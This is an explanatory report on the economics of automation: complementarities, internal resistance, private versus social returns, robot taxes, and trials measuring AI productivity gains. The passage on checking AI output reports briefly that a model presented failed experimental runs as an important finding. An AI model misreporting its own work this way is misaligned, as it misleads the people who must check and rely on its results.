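An office that only installs the software loses 5 because clerks still check each invoice by hand, as the old rules require. An office that only reorganises loses 3 because the new rules depend on information that only the software collects. An office that does both gains 12.

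Paul Milgrom and John Roberts built a theory of firms around cases like this. Activities are complements if doing more of one raises the return to doing more of the other. Here the software adds −5 to the old organisation but 15 to the new one. *The Economics of Modern Manufacturing* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1990) used the idea to explain why factories that adopted flexible machines also tended to change much else about how they worked. Many complements are profitable separately, but when each change loses money by itself, a careful firm can end up making neither. The computing department tries the software for six months and reports a loss, and the operations department tries the new rules and reports a loss too. Both reports are accurate, but a board that relies on them will turn down the gain of 12 from making both changes together.

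*The Matrix of Change*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, concludes that managers have to coordinate such changes centrally, and quotes the proverb that "you can't cross a chasm in two steps". Even managers who understand this may fail. *Complementarities and Systems* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1994) points out that a firm can seldom change everything at once, so its results may get much worse before the last change is made. The slump then gives opponents grounds to abandon the plan.

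Brynjolfsson and Hitt describe a medical manufacturer they call MacroMed, which spent heavily on computer-controlled machines so that it could make a wider range of products. It also ended piece-rate pay and let workers schedule the machines. The results were disappointing because workers kept running each machine as long as possible without switching products, a habit that had made sense with the old equipment. The new machines were flexible enough that workers could run them much like the old ones, and stocks of half-finished goods piled up. The company eventually moved the equipment to a new site with a handpicked young staff. Output improved so much that managers had the windows painted black to keep competitors from looking in.

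MacroMed is only one company, and Brynjolfsson and Hitt tell its story because it illustrates their theory, but it shows why a rival might buy the same machines and gain nothing. Sometimes the missing complement is outside the plant. According to *Why AI Readiness Is an Organizational Learning Problem, Not a Technology Purchase* (2026), General Motors used software to redesign a seat bracket. The new part was 40% lighter and 20% stronger than the old one, but the company never manufactured it, because its suppliers were set up for stamped steel.

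Complementarity can also make adoption sudden. If the software's annual cost fell by 6, the office would gain 1 from the software alone and would buy it. Reorganising would then add 17. A modest price cut would lead to both changes, after years in which price cuts had no visible effect.

Many automations need no such overhaul. In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) distinguish machines that take over a self-contained task, such as washing machines in a laundry, from machines whose task is tied to many others. They use this distinction to explain why telephone switching took so long to automate. Barcode scanners are of the second kind, because shops also needed inventory software, labelled packaging from suppliers and trained staff. Vaccines and antibiotics, however, spread quickly without significant changes in medical practice. Feigenbaum and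 Gross put hybrid corn in the same group as vaccines and antibiotics, but it is a doubtful example because, as David points out, it needed fertiliser and extra weeding.

### When the people who must make the change lose by it

In each case so far, the firm as a whole loses nothing by waiting, given what its managers know. But a delay can also benefit the people inside a firm at its owner's expense.

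Suppose the office pays its clerks $10 an invoice instead of a salary, which comes to the same $50,000 a year. The 12 clerks who will stay work a tenth slower during their first year with the software, so each loses $5,000. The owner could easily compensate them for the total of $60,000, which is a fifth of what the office saves in a year. Until then, all 12 have a reason to report that the software is no good. The owner doesn't process invoices and depends on those reports to find out whether it works. Employees misled owners in this way at some football makers in Sialkot, Pakistan.

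The eight clerks who will lose their jobs have more at stake, and they know the exceptions and unwritten rules that the redesign depends on. If they keep this to themselves and the redesign costs twice as much, the one-off cost rises to $2.4 million and the return falls from 20% to 12.5%. If the owner instead pays each of them a year's salary to help, the original cost rises by only $400,000 and the return is about 16%. Both sides would gain from that deal, but once the clerks have written the rules down, the owner no longer needs them, so they have to trust the owner to pay. The owner has to judge whether they have written down everything. Managers can be in the same position. A department head whose salary and standing come from running 20 people has little reason to recommend cutting the department to 12.

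An honest mistake about what is productive can look like this kind of resistance. MacroMed had already abolished piece rates, and Brynjolfsson and Hitt found no deliberate effort to undermine the change. One well-meaning worker told the researchers that the key to productivity was to avoid stopping the machine. Better pay would not have changed that worker's mind, because the worker thought the old way was more productive.

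### Whether these reasons can excuse any delay

A manager who has not got round to automating could cite any of these reasons. The manager could claim another $1.5 million in hidden costs, which would bring the invoice office's return down to 10%, and outsiders could not easily disprove the figure. Griliches' defence of profit had the same weakness, since he counted anything that put farmers off as a loss of profit. Enthusiasts can abuse the argument too, by blaming any failed automation on complements that are not yet in place. *Scarce Inputs and the Growth of Innovative Firms* points out that weak early results don't justify assuming later gains.

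Option value, at least, should eventually run out as a reason to wait. *Uncertainty, Information Acquisition, and Technology Adoption* (Ulu and Smith, 2009) describes a model by McCardle in which a firm adopts a technology if the expected benefit is above an upper threshold, rejects it if the benefit is below a lower one, and gathers information in between. As the firm's estimate improves, the two thresholds close in on the cost of adoption, so the firm must eventually decide. A firm that has been evaluating the same product for ten years does not fit this model. Waiting is easier to justify if the product changes every year, because old information then loses its value.

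The explanations also differ in which firms they expect to go first and in what would hurry the others along.

| Reason for waiting | Who should adopt first | What should speed adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden outlays | Firms with staff who have made the change elsewhere | Cheaper training and redesign, far more than a lower purchase price |
| Scale | The largest offices or plants | Lower fixed costs, higher wages, mergers, renting |
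| Option value | Firms that can cancel or resell | Published results, contracts with a way out |
| Complementarity | New firms and new sites | One manager in charge of all the changes |
| Conflicts inside the firm | Firms whose owners do the work themselves | Sharing the gains, changing how people are paid |

News that narrows the range of possible savings without changing the average should lead a firm that is waiting for information to automate sooner, but it should not affect a firm that is too small. A subsidy for software alone should help small offices but may do little for a firm that lacks the complements. If a project stays stalled after several price cuts but goes ahead once the clerks are offered a bonus, conflict probably caused the delay.

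Evidence on who adopts first is easier to collect than evidence of this kind, but harder to interpret. In *How Organizations Use AI*, Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) matched OpenAI's records of business customers to the accounts of listed American companies. Companies that had bought ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for organisations, were larger and more valuable than the rest, and spent more heavily on research and overheads. The comparison group may include firms that use a competitor's AI. That aside, the pattern fits both the threshold model, since large firms spread fixed costs more widely, and complementarity, since heavy spending on research and overheads may mean that much of the groundwork is already done. *Organizational Technology Ladders* (2026) gives some support to complementarity, because firms that had treated remote work as a lasting investment rather than a stopgap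 were better placed to use generative AI afterwards. Separating the two explanations would require comparing small firms that had done the groundwork with large firms that had not.

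## When what pays the firm does not pay society

A firm can calculate its profit correctly, hidden costs included, and still make society poorer by automating. The private return on an investment is what the firm gains. The social return also includes the gains and losses of customers, displaced workers and taxpayers. If the two are equal, the economy loses when a firm passes up a profitable automation, but if they differ, holding back may leave other people better off. This is a separate problem from the one Blume and Easley describe, in which competition lets the wrong firms grow.

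### When the two returns are equal

Leaving aside one-off costs, the invoice office saves $300,000 a year. In a competitive labour market, the eight displaced clerks would find jobs at the same wages, because their work is worth as much to other employers. They would then produce $400,000 worth of something else each year. The software uses $100,000 a year of other people's work and equipment. The country therefore gains $300,000 a year, the same as the office. If rivals copy the office and the price per invoice falls, the gain passes to customers but stays the same size.

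*Automation and Rent Dissipation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2025) shows that when labour markets are fully competitive, automation always raises total factor productivity, total consumption and the average wage, but can lower the pay of the workers whose tasks it takes over. Whether private returns match social returns depends on whether wages and prices reflect what things are worth in other uses, and most of the dispute is about wages.

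### Jobs that pay more than the alternative

Suppose a worker costs an employer $100 a day and could earn $80 elsewhere. Economists call the $20 difference a wage rent. If a machine can do the same work for $95, the employer switches and gains $5, the worker loses $20, and together they are $15 worse off. The economy loses the same $15 because it spends $95 on a machine to free a worker who produces $80 of output elsewhere. If the machine cost $70, the switch would be efficient, but the employer's gain of $30 would still exceed the social gain of $10.

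Workers earn rents when employers pay extra to discourage shirking, when unions bargain for higher pay, or when licensing rules limit who may do a job. Extra pay for a rare skill is not a rent, because other employers would pay for the skill too. Extra pay that makes up for unpleasant work is not a rent either.

The worker could offer to stay for $90, which would leave both sides better off than the machine does. Acemoglu and Restrepo accept that such bargaining would remove the inefficiency, but they assume rents are too rigid for it, for instance because a national contract fixes the wage or because lower pay would bring back the shirking.

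They then estimated the size of this effect in the United States between 1980 and 2016. Workers displaced by automation had been earning about 35% more than they could elsewhere, with estimates ranging from 19% to about 45% depending on the measure. The estimate based on the pay cuts that laid-off workers took in their next jobs was near the bottom of that range, and the one based on pay gaps between industries and occupations was nearer the top. Automation also tended to remove jobs that people seldom quit, which suggests that the high pay was not simply compensation for bad conditions. In total, cost savings from automation raised total factor productivity by 3% over the period, but the loss of jobs that paid more than workers could earn elsewhere offset 60–90% of that gain.

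A simplified version of their formula shows how they get such a large share. For every dollar the displaced workers could earn elsewhere, employers had been paying $1.35, a rent of 35%. Automation saved employers 30% of that $1.35, or 40.5 cents. The workers lost 35 cents, which offset 86% of the saving and left the economy a gain of 5.5 cents. With a rent of 20%, the workers' loss would offset 56% of the saving. With a rent of 50%, it would exceed the saving, and in the full model TFP falls by 0.47%.

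The 30% saving is an assumption. Lacking better data, Acemoglu and Restrepo took it from research on industrial robots in manufacturing and applied it to every industry. In the simplified formula, a saving of 40% would reduce the lost share to 65%, while a saving of 26% would leave no gain. The evidence that automation took well-paid jobs is therefore much firmer than the estimate of how much productivity was lost as a result.

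### Small savings

So-so automation can still be efficient. The $390,000 licence that saves the invoice office $10,000 a year also gains the country $10,000, provided the eight clerks can earn as much elsewhere. But if each clerk earns $1,250 more than the next employer would pay, or 2.5% of salary, the loss of this extra pay, or rent, cancels the social gain. If the licence cost $100,000, the rent would have to reach $37,500 per clerk to cancel it.

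Both versions of the software displace the same number of clerks, but the cheaper one leaves the office far more room to cut its price, which may bring in work and lead to hiring somewhere. So-so automation does little to lower prices or create work in this way. *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in US Wage Inequality* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2021) uses this kind of reasoning to explain how large changes in wage inequality can accompany modest productivity gains.

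### Taxes on workers and on machines

Taxes can also push firms towards automation that leaves the country worse off. *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) estimates the effective US tax rate on labour at 25.5–33.5%. The rate on software and equipment was about 20% in 2000, 10% in the 2010s and 5% after the tax reforms of 2017. About half of that fall came from rules that let firms deduct the cost of equipment sooner.

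The harm depends on what displaced workers do next. Suppose a worker costs an employer $100 and takes home $70, and a machine does the job for $90, of which $5 is tax. If the worker moves to another job that also costs its employer $100, the economy uses $85 of resources to get $100 of extra output. If the worker stops working, the economy gains only their free time, which is worth at most $70 to them because they were willing to work for that much. Society then loses at least $15, although the employer still saves $10.

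They estimate that the best rates would be about 18% on labour and 27% on capital. These rates would raise employment by 4% and shrink the range of automated tasks by 4.1%, but the welfare gain would be worth only 0.38% of consumption. If the government left existing rates alone, it could tax automation at about 10%, so that firms automated a task only if doing so cut its cost by more than that. The invoice office would then turn down the $390,000 licence, which saves 2.5%, and still buy the $100,000 one. A general tax on equipment would be less precise, because it would also discourage firms from buying better machines for work that machines already do.

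According to the Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025), the 2025 tax act has since let firms deduct the whole cost of equipment at once, instead of the 40% they could otherwise have deducted that year. The change is permanent for property acquired after January 19, 2025 (IRS 2026). The act also made earlier cuts in personal income tax permanent, so it lowered taxes on work as well. The Congressional Research Service estimates that the new deductions reduced the cost of using business equipment and other assets by 2.3%, enough to raise investment by about 1.4%. A change that small affects only firms that were nearly indifferent about investing, which are the firms considering so-so automation.

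Watson, writing for the Tax Foundation, an American think tank, disputes the whole argument in *Increasing the Tax Burden on Capital Investment and Automation Hurts Workers*. Watson argues that firms already deduct wages immediately, so immediate deduction for machines treats the two alike. Watson also cites estimates by Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman that put American taxes on labour only slightly above those on capital in 2018. The point about deductions is correct for the firm's own tax bill, but workers also pay income and payroll taxes on their wages, while an investment that only just breaks even bears no tax under immediate deduction. The size of the gap between labour and capital taxes is more doubtful, because it depends on how economists average taxes over very different kinds of capital.

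### Displaced workers who cannot borrow

Suppose automation costs a clerk $20,000 of income this year and produces gains worth $21,400 next year, all of which go to the clerk. A clerk who can borrow $20,000 at 5% owes $21,000 a year later and is $400 ahead. A clerk who cannot borrow has to cut spending now, and may need $23,000 next year to make up for it. The firm uses an interest rate of 5% in both cases, so it judges the investment worth making even if the clerk ends up worse off.

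In Beraja and Zorzi's model (*Inefficient Automation*, 2024), displaced workers need time to find new occupations, lose some of their skills when they move, and can borrow little against future earnings. The government in this model should therefore slow automation, even if it cares only about efficiency, not inequality. The best tax on automation starts at about 5%, rises to 7% over a decade and fades to nearly nothing by year 25. With the tax, automation takes 22 years to get halfway to its final level, instead of 16.

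The tax gives displaced workers a gain equivalent to 0.80% of their consumption, while other workers and later generations lose a little, and overall welfare rises by 0.20%. An earlier draft, Beraja and Zorzi (2022), reported a gain of 4%, so the size of the benefit depends on the details of the model. The tax is also a second-best remedy, because a government that could lend or give displaced workers enough money to get through the transition would not need it. However, giving them the same benefit through wage supplements would cost about $20,000 for the average displaced worker.

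### Customers that other firms lose

Displaced workers also spend less, and most of the sales that disappear belong to firms other than the one that dismissed them. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, make this the basis of a model in which competing firms automate too much even though they all foresee the result. It makes these assumptions:

- A sector has several identical firms, which choose once, at the same time, what share of their tasks to automate.
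- A machine produces as much as the worker it replaces and costs less, but each further task is harder to automate than the last.
- Wages are fixed, and displaced workers recover only part of their income from new jobs or benefits.
- Workers spend a fixed part of their income on the sector's products, and owners spend none of theirs.
- The price adjusts until firms sell everything they make, and they share the revenue equally.

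Write *w* for the wage, *λ* for the part of their income that workers spend in the sector, and *η* for the part of lost income that displaced workers recover. Each automated task then costs the sector

ℓ = *λ*(1 − *η*)*w*

in sales. With *N* firms, the one that automates bears only ℓ/*N*.

In one of their numerical cases, scaled to a wage of $100, the machine costs $30, workers spend half their income in the sector and displaced workers recover 30% of their pay. Each task a firm automates saves it $70 and destroys $35 of sales, but the loss is spread across seven firms, so the firm itself loses only $5. The cost of fitting the machine into the firm's work rises steadily, from nothing for the first task to $100 for the last. Each firm keeps automating until that cost reaches $65, which happens at 65% of tasks. If the seven firms decided together, they would count the whole $35 loss and stop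 at 35%. Each would then earn about $6.10 more per job than with no automation, compared with about $1.60 more when they decide separately.

A firm that holds back alone is still hurt by its rivals' layoffs and gives up its own savings, so promises of restraint don't last. In the model, a monopolist would automate 35% of tasks, while a very large number of competitors would automate 70%. Competition pushes firms past the point where their combined profit is highest, whereas Alchian and Friedman expected it to push industries towards whatever is profitable. A universal basic income or a tax on profits would not change any firm's choice, but a tax of $30 on each automated task would bring the share down to 35%.

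Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas show that the gap narrows but does not close if wages fall or owners spend some of their profits in the sector. If owners spent half their income in the sector, as workers do, firms would still automate 61% of tasks.

Firms in the model produce the same quantity of goods whether they automate 35% or 65% of tasks, and they sell those goods for less when spending falls. Much of the revenue that firms lose is therefore a gain to buyers, but the model's measure of welfare counts only the money incomes of workers and owners. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that this measure understates the gain in real consumption from AI that raises output. The model also has no central bank to cut interest rates when spending weakens. The real loss to the economy is the output of people who stay out of work, and its size depends on how quickly they find new jobs.

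There is no direct evidence for the mechanism yet. It would show up as falling profits alongside mass layoffs, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that displacement has not reached the necessary scale.

### Why automation can also be too slow

The same model gives the opposite result if displaced workers end up in better-paid jobs. If they earn 120% of their old wage, each automated task adds $10 to the sector's sales, and most of that goes to rivals. Together, the seven firms would want to automate 80% of tasks, but each chooses about 71%. In the past, though, many displaced workers suffered large and lasting cuts in earnings.

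Automation can create new work by making a product cheaper. Watson gives the example of cash machines, which reduced the number of tellers at each American bank branch while the number of branches grew. Watson also cites a study of robots in 17 countries between 1993 and 2007, which found higher wages and productivity and no effect on total hours worked, though low-skilled workers may have lost out. New tasks that would have appeared without automation are a weaker defence of it. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute almost all of the 30% rise in American TFP between 1980 and 2016 to technologies other than automation, including some that created new tasks. Those technologies helped workers, but that does not make an inefficient use of automation efficient.

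Early adopters also teach later ones. Suppose the first office to automate would save only $120,000 a year on a full outlay of $1.5 million. It would earn 8% on money that costs 10%, a loss of $300,000 in present value, so it would not invest. But five later offices might each save $100,000 by drawing on its trained staff and published mistakes. The industry would then gain $200,000 from an investment that no single office would make. This is the social side of the problem David describes, in which costs fall only as more firms adopt.

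| Why the returns differ | Firms automate | The result depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Wage rents | Too much | Pay that does not fall when a machine threatens the job |
| Heavier taxes on labour than on machines | Too much | Displaced workers leaving work altogether |
| Workers who cannot borrow | Too quickly | Earnings that fall first and recover later |
| Lost sales at other firms | Too much | Displaced workers earning less than before |
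| Added sales at other firms | Too little | Displaced workers earning more than before |
| Know-how that spreads to others | Too little | Later adopters learning from earlier ones |

Nobody has added up these effects for a single technology, and some cannot occur together, because displaced workers as a group cannot earn both more and less than before. For displaced workers in the United States since 1980, the evidence of overshooting is stronger, but the gains to later adopters may matter more when a technology is new and few firms know how to use it.

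### How large a robot tax should be

Even a government that wanted to slow automation might need only a small tax. In *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, Costinot and Werning studied how heavily to tax new technology to limit inequality when income tax alone cannot fully compensate the losers. MIT's *Should we tax robots?* reports their answer for the United States as 1% to 3.7% of a robot's value. The best tax may even fall as automation spreads and inequality grows. They also show that technological progress is still welcome when the government's tax tools are limited.

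Their result is consistent with the larger taxes in other models, because each tax corrects a different problem. Acemoglu and colleagues want to raise employment that is too low, and Beraja and Zorzi want to give people who can't borrow more time. The highest tax, $30 on a task that earns a worker $100, comes from Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, whose mechanism has the least evidence behind it.

A 3.7% tax on the invoice office's $300,000 installation would cost about $11,000, or two weeks of savings, and would hardly delay the purchase. If habit keeps an office with that much to gain from buying, other people probably lose along with its owner. Passing up the $390,000 licence would cost the country at most $10,000 a year, and the country may well gain.

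## How large the returns are on single tasks

The invoice office's return of 100% rests on the supplier's claim that the software does the work of eight clerks. Researchers can check a claim like that in two ways. In a trial, they let some people use a tool, or allow it on some tasks, and compare the speed and quality of the work with and without the tool. In a cost estimate, they add up what a firm would pay to build and run a system good enough for the task, and compare the total with the wages of the people who do it now.

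### Trials of a tool on one task

In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the tool, so the groups differ at the start only by luck. Some results are in tasks per hour and others in time per task, which makes them look further apart than they are. A worker who completes 15% more tasks an hour spends 13% less time on each, because 1 ÷ 1.15 is 0.87. A worker who works twice as fast spends 50% less.

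Early trials of generative AI found large gains. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, by Imas, reviews the research up to March 2026. In a 2023 paper, developers using the first version of GitHub Copilot, which suggests code, wrote a small web server in 56% less time. The same year, 758 consultants at BCG tried GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. On tasks that suited the model, they worked 25% faster and graders rated their results 40% higher. On a task the researchers chose because it was beyond the model's abilities, consultants who used GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer. The average gain in a trial therefore depends a good deal on which tasks the researchers choose.

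Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents doing their ordinary jobs at a large American software firm. The firm introduced an AI assistant in stages in 2020 and 2021, using an early model from OpenAI's GPT series. With the assistant, agents resolved 14–15% more issues an hour. The least experienced gained 30–35%, and the most skilled gained almost nothing. Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Position*, call this a field experiment, but the firm did not randomize when most agents got the assistant, so the result holds only if the agents who got it early would otherwise have improved at the same rate as those who got it later.

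A gain of that size would free the time of fewer than three of the invoice office's 20 clerks. The supplier claims eight, which would require a time saving of 40%. The support assistant also left the agent in charge of every conversation, so it automated nothing unless the firm then employed fewer agents for the same number of calls.

### Experienced developers, with and without AI

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, got a less favourable result in a trial between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and change, listed 246 tasks of about two hours each in projects they knew well. METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each task. Most of them used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers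 had expected AI to speed them up by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had sped them up by 20%, as Imas notes. A manager who asks staff whether a tool saves time may therefore get a confident but wrong answer.

In August 2025, METR (2026) began a second trial with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. By then many used agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which carry out whole tasks instead of suggesting lines of code.

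| Trial | Developers | Change in time per task with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| February–June 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025, original developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero, but they probably understate the speedup from AI. METR had cut developers' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and a growing number refused to do half their work without AI. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided any issue that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. Randomisation cannot correct for this, because those tasks never entered the trial. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, think developers were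 probably faster with AI by early 2026, but call their data "only very weak evidence" of how much faster.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) describes a pilot in which every participant had eight hours of active work to speed up the same program, which adapts an AI model to a new use. Each was randomly assigned either Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Nobody worked without AI, so the pilot measures the gain from one model generation to another, not the return on using AI. But if a single year brings a change that large, a firm deciding in late 2026 can learn little from the slowdown measured in early 2025.

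### What it costs to replace the worker

In January 2024, Maja Svanberg and colleagues at MIT published a cost estimate for computer vision, software that interprets images. They asked people who knew each task how accurate a system would have to be. They estimated what a firm would pay to adapt an existing vision model to that standard and keep it running. They then compared this with the wages the firm paid for the task.

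One of their examples is a bakery with five bakers, each earning $48,000 a year and spending about 6% of the time checking ingredients by eye. A camera and a trained model could in principle do the checking, but they would save at most $14,400 a year, far less than a custom system would cost. Across the American economy outside farming, they found that only 23% of the wages paid for vision tasks would be worth replacing. Most of the rest would not be, because, as in the bakery, a single firm did too little of the task to justify the cost of a system.

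That figure is now out of date because it assumed that each firm had to adapt a model with its own data. Suppose the bakery instead rents a general-purpose model that charges one cent to check a photograph, and takes 200 photographs a day. This would cost $730 a year, so the price of the model would no longer be an obstacle. The remaining obstacle is that the model would free only 6% of the working day, or about half an hour, for each of five people. Together, that is about a third of one baker's working day, which is too little for the bakery to cut a job.

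Reading X-rays is a vision task with expensive workers and large volumes, so it should be among the first tasks that are profitable to automate. A Swedish trial called MASAI, which Imas also reviews, randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening with specialised AI software of the early 2020s. The software sorted scans by risk, and most of the low-risk ones went to a single radiologist. Radiologists made 61,248 readings in the AI group and 109,692 in the other, or 44% fewer with AI, and found 338 cancers at screening with AI against 262 without it. This is automation in the strict sense, and quality did not suffer. The trial does not settle the financial return, which depends on how the value of the radiologists' time saved compares with the price of the software.

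### Work that someone still has to check

Scans and code are easier to score than most office work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has been testing models on its own staff's work. In its *How close is AI to taking my job?* (February 2026), a researcher had Claude Opus 4.5 analyse data and write an article about the results. The draft looked fine at first glance but had so many faults that the researcher would rather have rewritten it from scratch.

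By October 2026 the group had a larger set of tasks, including graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results as it would grade an employee's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. In November, Hong (2026) tested six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. None met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks.

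A score of 82% does not mean that the model saves 82% of the work, because someone who knows enough to catch its mistakes still has to check its output. In one October task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with limits so tight that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, and then presented those failures as an important finding.

The saving depends on how long the catching takes. Write *h* for the time a person needs to do a task by hand, *c* for the time to check the machine's version, and *p* for the share of tasks the person must then redo. Using the machine saves time only if

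*c* + *p* × *h* < *h*

Suppose an invoice takes a clerk 20 minutes by hand, and the software gets a quarter of invoices wrong. If checking each one takes 4 minutes, redoing the wrong ones by hand adds an average of 5 minutes, for a total of 9 minutes and a saving of 55%. If mistakes are hard to spot and a check takes 15 minutes, the average is still 20 minutes and the software saves no time. A model that gets better without getting easier to check may therefore add little until it is good enough for people to stop checking. Epoch reached that point with one task. Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable basic chart at the first attempt, so the group now partly automates that step and has dropped it from the test. The average score therefore leaves out work that AI already does well.

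### From the task to the firm

Suppose a trial finds that a tool saves 30% of the time on certain tasks. Those tasks account for 20% of the firm's labour cost, and labour accounts for 60% of its total cost. Then

saving = time saved × tasks' share of labour cost × labour's share of total cost

= 0.30 × 0.20 × 0.60 = 3.6% of total cost

Consider a firm that spends $10 million a year, including $6 million on wages, of which $1.2 million goes to these tasks. A 30% saving on the tasks is $360,000, or 3.6% of the firm's total spending. If the firm keeps 5 cents of profit from each dollar of sales, that saving raises its profit by about two thirds, at least until competitors do the same and prices fall.

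The firm saves the full $360,000 only if it pays for fewer hours or fills the freed hours with work worth as much. If half the freed time is lost, as it might be at the bakery, the saving is 1.8% of total cost. If the tool and its upkeep cost 1%, 0.8% is left. Cho and colleagues model this loss by multiplying AI's contribution by two factors between 0 and 1, one for whether the hierarchy helps the people who deploy the AI and one for whether staff have reason to use it well. With both at 0.8, the 3.6% shrinks to 2.3%. They have not measured either factor, so the formula is more a reminder that savings can be lost than an estimate of how much.

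The simple calculation can also come out too low, because it assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, when they may do far more of the tasks that have become faster. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, starts from a report that Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa calculates that their total output more than doubled, a smaller rise because coding is only part of their job. This assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before, and others at METR disagree with the modelling.

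That assumption matters because people given a fast tool often choose different tasks. Some developers in the second METR trial said they now attempted work that suited agents. METR (2026) therefore asked about speed and value separately in a later survey of AI users, defining value by what "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable". Someone who writes ten reports in the time of one is working much faster, but may add little value if only one of the reports is read.

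### When the next step cannot keep up

Writing and testing code takes up roughly 25–35% of the work in making software, according to *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026). The rest is understanding what customers need, reviewing, debugging, meetings and documentation. If writing and testing code took no time and nothing else changed, a team could finish between 1.33 and 1.54 times as much work.

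Code review may reduce the gain further, because a colleague has to read finished code before it joins the product. Suppose a team writes 100 changes a week and its reviewers can handle 110. If an AI agent raises the number written to 130, the team finishes 110, a gain of 10% instead of 30%, and the review queue grows by 20 changes a week. After eleven weeks, the reviewers have two weeks of work waiting.

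Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found something close to this in the work records of 718 companies from January 2021 to March 2026, comparing companies that had adopted AI tools with others that had not yet done so. Coding agents raised the number of lines written by 30% and of pull requests, which are changes submitted for review, by 23%. The number of finished issues and projects rose only slightly, which could be chance, and the data rule out a rise of more than 12%. Reviews took longer, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision. The companies did not save on wages either, as agents had no detectable effect on total employment, and the estimates rule out a fall of more than 2.9%.

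In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026, a period that includes the releases of Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 models. The company met its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21 a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026.

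A developer's output rose by about 12% when they began using AI and kept rising as they used it more. By comparing developers with colleagues in the same month, He et al. attribute a roughly 1.5-fold increase to AI. The rest of the increase came in early 2026, for all developers at once, and He et al. cannot tell from their data whether AI caused it. Developers chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it, so heavy users may have been more productive anyway. Estimates of the average effect of adoption from other statistical methods range from about 14% to 42%.

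The median pull request nearly doubled in length, which is good evidence that the developers were not simply splitting their work into smaller pieces to please their managers. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. Adoption raised output by 44% in repositories that the company had started since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. This may help explain why METR's developers, who worked on mature projects, did so badly in early 2025.

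Code review came under strain first, because the number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, doubling each reviewer's load. The company coped mostly by letting software do the reviewing. The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, the share that got a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%, and the share that got an automated review rose from 19% to 84%. The share of changes the company had to reverse did not rise, but reversals are a crude measure of quality, and faults that make code hard to maintain can take years to surface. In the earlier inequality, the company reduced *c*, the time spent checking, without knowing for certain what happened to *p*.

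The apparent return depends heavily on what is counted. The company's spending on Claude Code, its main coding agent, rose from $42 per developer a month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. Suppose a developer costs $15,000 a month. If 46% more pull requests, the precise figure behind He and colleagues' estimate, meant 46% more useful work, each developer would produce an extra $6,900 a month, or about $8 for every dollar spent. If useful work rose by 12%, the largest increase consistent with Chen and Stratton's data, the gain would be $1,800, or about $2 per dollar. If it did not rise at all, the company would lose the $856. The companies in Chen and Stratton's data probably spent less on AI, so these figures are only a rough guide to how much the return can vary for the same tool at the same price.

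### Reorganisation, scale and time

A trial on one task leaves the rest of the firm unchanged. If the invoice office gains from the software only when it also reorganises, a trial of the software alone will show a loss, however large the sample. Imas points out that people in trials also tend to get instructions and training that ordinary workers do not, and this biases the measured gains upward. Trials that randomise whole firms can capture both effects, and company accounts can show some of the result.

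Short trials can mislead for the same reason. A trial of a few weeks at the company that doubled its output would have measured the first 12% gain and missed the later growth. A short trial can also miss a loss. In a 2025 experiment that Imas describes, 52 software engineers learned an unfamiliar programming library, half of them with AI. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance, but scored 50% on a test of what they had learned, compared with 67% for the others. The widest gap was in finding errors in code, the skill a reviewer needs most.

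The value of what a tool produces changes when many people use it. Language models make writing a book much quicker, and Imas cites research by Imke Reimers and Joel Waldfogel that found the number of new books tripled between 2022 and 2025. Average quality fell, mostly because of newcomers. The top 1,000 new titles each month in each category were better than before, but the top 100 were not. A trial could have measured the hours each author saved, but the number of books competing for the same readers depended on how many other authors had the tool.

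## How telephone exchanges and factories were automated

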